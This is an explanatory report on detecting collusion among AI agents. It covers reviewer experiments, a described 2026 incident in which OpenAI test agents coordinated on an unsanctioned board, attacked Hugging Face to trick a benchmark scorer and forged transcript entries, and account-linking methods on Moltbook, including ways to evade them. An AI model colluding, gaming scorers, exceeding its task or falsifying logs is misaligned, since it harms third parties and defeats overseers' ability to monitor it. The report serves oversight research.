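Rose and colleagues studied this with a set-up designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents repeatedly had to accept or reject each other's work. A bug limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough for the other to check its work properly. Sometimes they accepted it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds.

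The probes trained on NARCBench transferred poorly to these rounds. Three of the five methods had an AUROC of about 0.5, and the best reached 0.73. A language-model judge that read the agents' explanations helped even less, finding an openly collusive reason in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

Mohsin and Rahman reached the opposite conclusion about text. Their probe did no better than chance on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, but a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same episodes. Mohsin and Rahman attribute the classifier's result to the agents discussing their collusion openly in the channel. Rose and colleagues searched the agents' justifications for their verdicts and their later reflections, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An agent that arranges a favour with its partner has little reason to mention it when justifying the verdict,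 so an overseer should read the agents' conversation as well as their justifications.

It is also unclear how much of this was collusion. Rose and colleagues define a colluding group as having at least two members, but they counted rounds in which only one agent behaved collusively. They acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. An agent that accepts work it can't check may be lenient towards everybody.

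To show that two agents favour each other, an investigator has to compare how a reviewer treats its partner's work with how it treats equally good work by others. Raw approval rates can mislead. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 pieces of work from its partner and 100 from other agents, and an outsider grades each piece as sound or flawed.

| | Partner's work | Other agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pieces | 80 | 40 |
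| Flawed pieces | 20 | 60 |
| Approval rate of a fair reviewer | 80% | 50% |
| Approval rate of a biased reviewer | 88% | 50% |

The fair reviewer approves 95% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, whoever wrote it. Its partner's approval rate is 30 points higher than the other agents' only because the partner's work is better. The biased reviewer differs only in approving 60% of its partner's flawed work. This raises the partner's overall approval rate by 8 points, which an investigator could easily miss. But when work is flawed, the biased reviewer approves its partner's three times as often as the other agents'.

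The outsider should not know who wrote the work or run on the same language model as the reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. If the outsider overlooks the same flaws as the reviewer, it will grade the partner's flawed work as sound, and the data will not show the favouritism. An operator can rely less on graders by planting known flaws. Mohsin and Rahman's code-review task uses flaws such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. The operator could insert the same flaws into work by different agents and count how many each reviewer lets through.

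A difference that remains at equal quality can have several causes. The reviewer may respond to its partner's name, recognise its style, return an earlier favour, or share its blind spots because both run on the same model. To test for the first cause, the investigator could change the author's name on the same piece of work and see whether the verdict changes. To help distinguish the others, the investigator could give the same flawed work to a copy of the reviewer that has never worked with the partner. If the copy also approves it, the shared model or the style of the work is a more likely cause than a deal between the two agents. If the copy rejects it, the history between the agents probably matters.

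The agent experiments here can't show whether models favour copies of themselves, because most groups contained copies of only one model. To test this, each model should review equally flawed work by its own copies and by other models, with the author's name hidden in half of the cases. Operators can act on the risk before the results are in. If a reviewer misses its partner's flaws only because they share a model, that isn't collusion, but the flawed code still gets through, and a reviewer running on a different model may catch it.

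## Deployed agents: incident records and agents with no identifiable owner

Unlike experimenters, who know which agents they told to collude, investigators of a real incident have to work this out from whatever records survive. They have the best chance when one company ran all the agents and kept the logs. This was the case in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

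### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The agents were working separately on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI system can exploit security flaws, and were not supposed to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents went on to join the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

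The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote. To check whether the transcripts covered most of the participants, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

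Without the messages, the agents' similar behaviour would have proved little about coordination. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Hundreds of copies of one model might independently look for the same way to cheat. But the messages on the board showed agents dividing up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own task to run experiments for the rest. A monitor that flagged only agents that gained by making others worse off could have missed these agents.

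Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks, and less to steal answers. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was unethical and outside their task, but also described helping the group as useful. They may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether this training caused the cooperation.

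The records were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries because agents had found a way to log one command while running another. The false entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but a careful forgery would have been harder to spot. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This affects their account of the agents' motives more than their count of messages.

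### How long it took to notice

Agents had used an earlier board since May, and OpenAI's staff came across signs of it several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents that were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
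| 5 July | An outage led responders to evidence of tampering | OpenAI took the affected system offline, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Agents started a new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection 12 days after the new board started and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the old one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

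The discovery began with an ordinary security alert, not a test for coordination. OpenAI made the connection when it found that its agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. The earlier boards had given OpenAI more direct evidence of coordination, but OpenAI says their significance was not apparent to its incident-response leaders. The safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, which it says would have flagged the attack, were not running during the tests.

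### Linking accounts on an open platform

On a public platform with agents from thousands of operators, nobody has complete logs. Investigators can see what each account posts, but usually not the agent's reasoning or private messages. They can still look for accounts that repeatedly do the same unusual thing at nearly the same time, a method used in research on social media manipulation. This requires only the time and target of public actions, unlike network scoring of trading accounts, which requires records of who traded with whom.

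Suppose a site has 100 posts in a day, and accounts A, B and C each comment on 10 of them within ten minutes of publication. A and B share six of these posts, and C shares five with each of them. If the accounts had picked posts at random, any two of them would share one post on average (10 × 10/100), and the chance of sharing five or more would be about 1 in 1,500. The investigator therefore links all three. Account D comments early on 50 posts, five of which it shares with A. They would share five on average by chance (50 × 10/100), so the investigator doesn't link A and D.

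Among 1,000 unconnected accounts as active as A, about 335 pairs would share at least five posts by chance, but only about three groups of three accounts would have every pair sharing that many. Investigators therefore look for clusters of linked accounts, such as A, B and C, and give them more weight than single pairs.

The calculation changes if some posts are more popular than others. If 10 of the 100 posts attracted half of every account's early comments, two unconnected accounts would share 2.8 posts on average, and nearly 4% of pairs would share at least five. One solution is to give popular posts less weight, for example by counting each shared post as 1 divided by the number of accounts that commented on it early. Six shared posts with three early commenters each would then count as 2 in total, while six with 60 early commenters each would count as 0.1 in total.

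Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (*MoltGraph*, 2026) applied a version of this method to Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. They recorded an episode whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and linked the agents that took part. In 30 days of data on 11,874 agents, they found 5,479 episodes on posts. The average episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

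Posts with a coordination episode received 506% more comments and upvotes in their first five days than similar posts without one. Part of this difference is circular, because a post needs a burst of comments or upvotes to count as having an episode. Excluding accounts linked to running the platform removed more than half of the coordinated posts and reduced the difference to 365%.

Many of the episodes may be innocent. Moltbook agents often wake at set intervals to check the site, so agents that wake at the same time may respond to the same new posts. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that coordination isn't necessarily malicious. They used the platform's spam flags to label some activity as suspicious, but nobody has confirmed those cases, so the labels can't show how often the method is wrong.

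### Checking flagged accounts by hand

One later study of Moltbook did check some of its flags. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) flagged an account as a possible "puppet" if it posted exceptionally often, posted at least three times in a row less than a second apart, repeated nearly identical text, or was one of more than ten accounts that posted in the same thread within five seconds.

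At least one signal flagged 115,232 of the 174,458 active accounts, or 66.1%. The researchers inspected 200 of the flagged accounts and judged 94% of the flags correct. If the 6% error rate holds for all flagged accounts, the method wrongly flagged about 6,900 of them.

The researchers did not measure recall, because there is no set of Moltbook accounts whose operators are known. But their figures imply a minimum false-positive rate. Even if all 59,226 unflagged accounts were innocent, the method would have flagged about 10% of the innocent accounts. If some of the unflagged accounts were puppets, the rate would be higher because there would be fewer innocent accounts. A test can have a false-positive rate of 10% even when about 94% of its flags are correct, if most accounts are puppets.

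Requiring two signals reduced the flagged share to 37.0%, and requiring three left only 32 accounts. The two signals were almost always rapid posting, which flagged 98,504 accounts, and repeated text, which flagged 80,960. High volume flagged 410 accounts and synchronised posting flagged 27. A simple script that reposts one message every half-second would trigger both common signals, so the second adds less evidence than an independent test would.

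The common signals are also hard to interpret. Rapid posting shows that software runs an account, which is expected on a site for AI agents. Repeated text may come from a single badly configured agent. Synchronised posting is the most direct test of whether separate accounts act together, but it flagged almost no accounts.

### Telling human-directed agents from autonomous ones

Moltbook became famous because its agents appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. To test whether people were behind this, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measured how regularly each account posted. Many of the agents run on a system called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. A person who prompts an agent by hand interrupts that schedule.

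Li applied the coefficient of variation, which the variance screen uses for bids, to the time between posts. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a coefficient of 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

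An agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes, which makes low scores harder to get than they seem. If it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient is

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts half of the time scores 0.71 and lands in the middle group, even if nobody prompts it. It would have to post more than 75% of the time to count as autonomous. Such an agent can never score above 1, so something else must explain the accounts in the human-influenced group. That could be human prompting, but an outage or a changed schedule could also produce a high score.

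Regular posting doesn't rule out human direction either. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write instructions to spread spam and then leave the agent to follow them on schedule. At best, Li's measure detects people who intervene while the agent is running.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that scheduled agents came back before people did. The two figures cover different periods, so both may be correct, but the explanations contradict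 each other. The shutdown can't validate the method, because either group returning first would seem to confirm it. The timing scores also had no significant relationship with promotional language or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts on the social network X.

The conclusion about the famous posts is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Li traced each of six themes to the first account that posted about it, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. But only four of the accounts had a usable timing score. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

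Li's evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all comments in the first dataset, and almost all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li first attributes all four accounts to a single operator, but later acknowledges that the variety in their comments suggests either several operators or one that deliberately varied the text. The timing shows that the accounts were connected, but not who ran them.

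### What "no accountable owner" can mean

The simplest case is an agent whose operator exists but is unknown. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that agents register with an access key and that linking them to a human operator is optional. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Li also cites a 404 Media investigation that found a security flaw let people post as any agent, so posts under an agent's name might not have come from its owner, even if the owner was known.

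Ownership appears much less concentrated in the MoltGraph data, which contain 9,019 linked X accounts for 11,874 agents. Both figures could be right if most of the mass-registered agents never posted. But an X account doesn't prove identity, so these links need checking too. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion all list the same X account, which could mean they have one owner or the data contain an error.

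An agent may also change so much that it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer who responds to a penalty on one model by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing it under a new name. There is no agreement on how large a change makes a new agent. Resetting an agent can also erase its record, which weakens any penalty that depends on its future reputation. If a developer has published the model for anyone to download, modified copies may be running without the developer's knowledge.

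In other cases an agent has too many possible owners, because one company may train the model, a second write its instructions, a third supply its tools and a fourth deploy it. Idowu and colleagues warn that an audit may find a collusive outcome without showing which agent, component or training decision caused it, and that penalising the company that deployed the agents may be unfair if it did not program the behaviour. This is a serious problem for assigning blame, but the harm can sometimes be stopped anyway. For example, OpenAI didn't need to decide which of its 1,200 agents was most responsible before it shut down the evaluation.

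The hardest case is software on a blockchain. A program stored there can keep running after its author has left, and if nobody kept the power to change it, a court has no one it could usefully order to switch it off. Large language models need too much computation to run on a blockchain in practice, so an agent that uses one would probably keep its money and rules on the blockchain and run its model on an ordinary server. An authority could approach the company that hosts the server, although the agent might be able to pay for hosting elsewhere.

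### Identifiers, registries and deployment records

An *agent identifier* is a lasting label that an agent presents whenever it acts, and a *registry* records which person or organisation is responsible for each identifier. With both, a platform could count operators directly instead of estimating their number from behaviour as researchers did with Ethereum bidders. The identifier would work best if it were tied to the operator, because a label attached to a model loses its meaning once someone modifies the model.

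A deployment record would show which model, instructions and tools the operator was using at a given time. Idowu and colleagues recommend documenting an agent's design, including its objectives and any additional training, and logging actions, changes to memory and messages between agents. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and some agents had falsified their entries. A useful log would therefore also timestamp each action reliably and be stored where agents can't alter it.

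Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, which would make it harder for them to form lasting partnerships. Changing pseudonyms would also defeat account linking, which relies on following each account from one post to the next. A platform could avoid this conflict by showing other agents a temporary name and keeping the permanent identifier for its own investigators.

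Idowu and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no globally accepted standard for a model's identity. Standards do exist for connecting agents. Li mentions Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents coordinate directly, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools. But a platform that can communicate with an agent may still not know who will pay if the agent causes harm.

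Most existing rules on pricing and trading, including FINRA's self-trade rule and the European Commission's guidelines on pricing algorithms, depend on knowing which firm is involved, so they don't adequately cover agents with no identifiable owner.

### Deposits and limits on access

A deposit gives a platform something to take from an operator it can't find. Suppose an operator can earn $20 by misusing an account, and the platform catches 40% of such accounts. A deposit of more than $50 would make the misuse unprofitable on average, since 40% of $50 is $20. Someone running 88 accounts would have to deposit more than $4,400. But if the platform also wrongly flags 10% of honest accounts, a $50 deposit costs honest operators an average of $5 per account unless they can appeal. The detection method therefore has to be more accurate than one whose flags only lead to an investigation.

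Platforms can also limit what an agent may do without identifying anyone. Idowu and colleagues propose first restricting a suspicious agent to low-value dealings, then suspending it, and finally banning it. A platform could also cut the agent off from communication channels or tools. The platform would act on the behaviour without first proving who intended it, as electricity operators do when they replace excessive offers. Exchanges and other services could refuse to deal with a program on a blockchain even though they can't stop it from running.

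The evidence from Moltbook on such measures is encouraging but limited. Li reports that the four high-volume accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after the platform intervened. However, nearly all their comments came on a single day, so they might have stopped anyway. New high-volume accounts also partly replaced them. A ban has little lasting effect if the operator can open another account for free, so it works better combined with a deposit.

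### Privacy, cost and evasion

A registry would create its own privacy risk. *Form Without Function* (2026) points out that Moltbook's data combine owners' personal information with their agents' credentials. A thief could use such data to identify people and take control of their agents, and Wiz found Moltbook's database completely unsecured. A registry could seal names until an investigator shows good reason to see them. This would protect operators with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous, but it would slow the response to an attack in progress.

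Reading detailed records is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to examine some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. Many of those transcripts were exceptionally long, so most agents' transcripts would cost less to read. But at that price, reading one transcript for each of the accounts that Lu and colleagues studied would cost over $50 million. A platform would have to run cheap screens on every account and closely read only the records of those flagged. Honest operators would also have to pay to keep the logs, which would burden a hobbyist more than a large company.

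People already evade the simpler controls. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed Moltbook's verification of agents to run large spam campaigns. An operator who knows that a screen checks for comments posted within ten minutes of each other can spread the comments over an hour, and one who knows about Li's measure can prompt an agent at regular intervals. Idowu and colleagues expect that agents could learn similar tricks, such as adding random variation to their actions or changing how they coordinate.

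Registered operators could also rent their identifiers to people who don't want to register. A sudden change of model and instructions in an agent's deployment records might be a sign of this, though honest operators change them too. A deposit gives operators a reason to be careful about whom they rent to, because they lose the money no matter who was using the agent.
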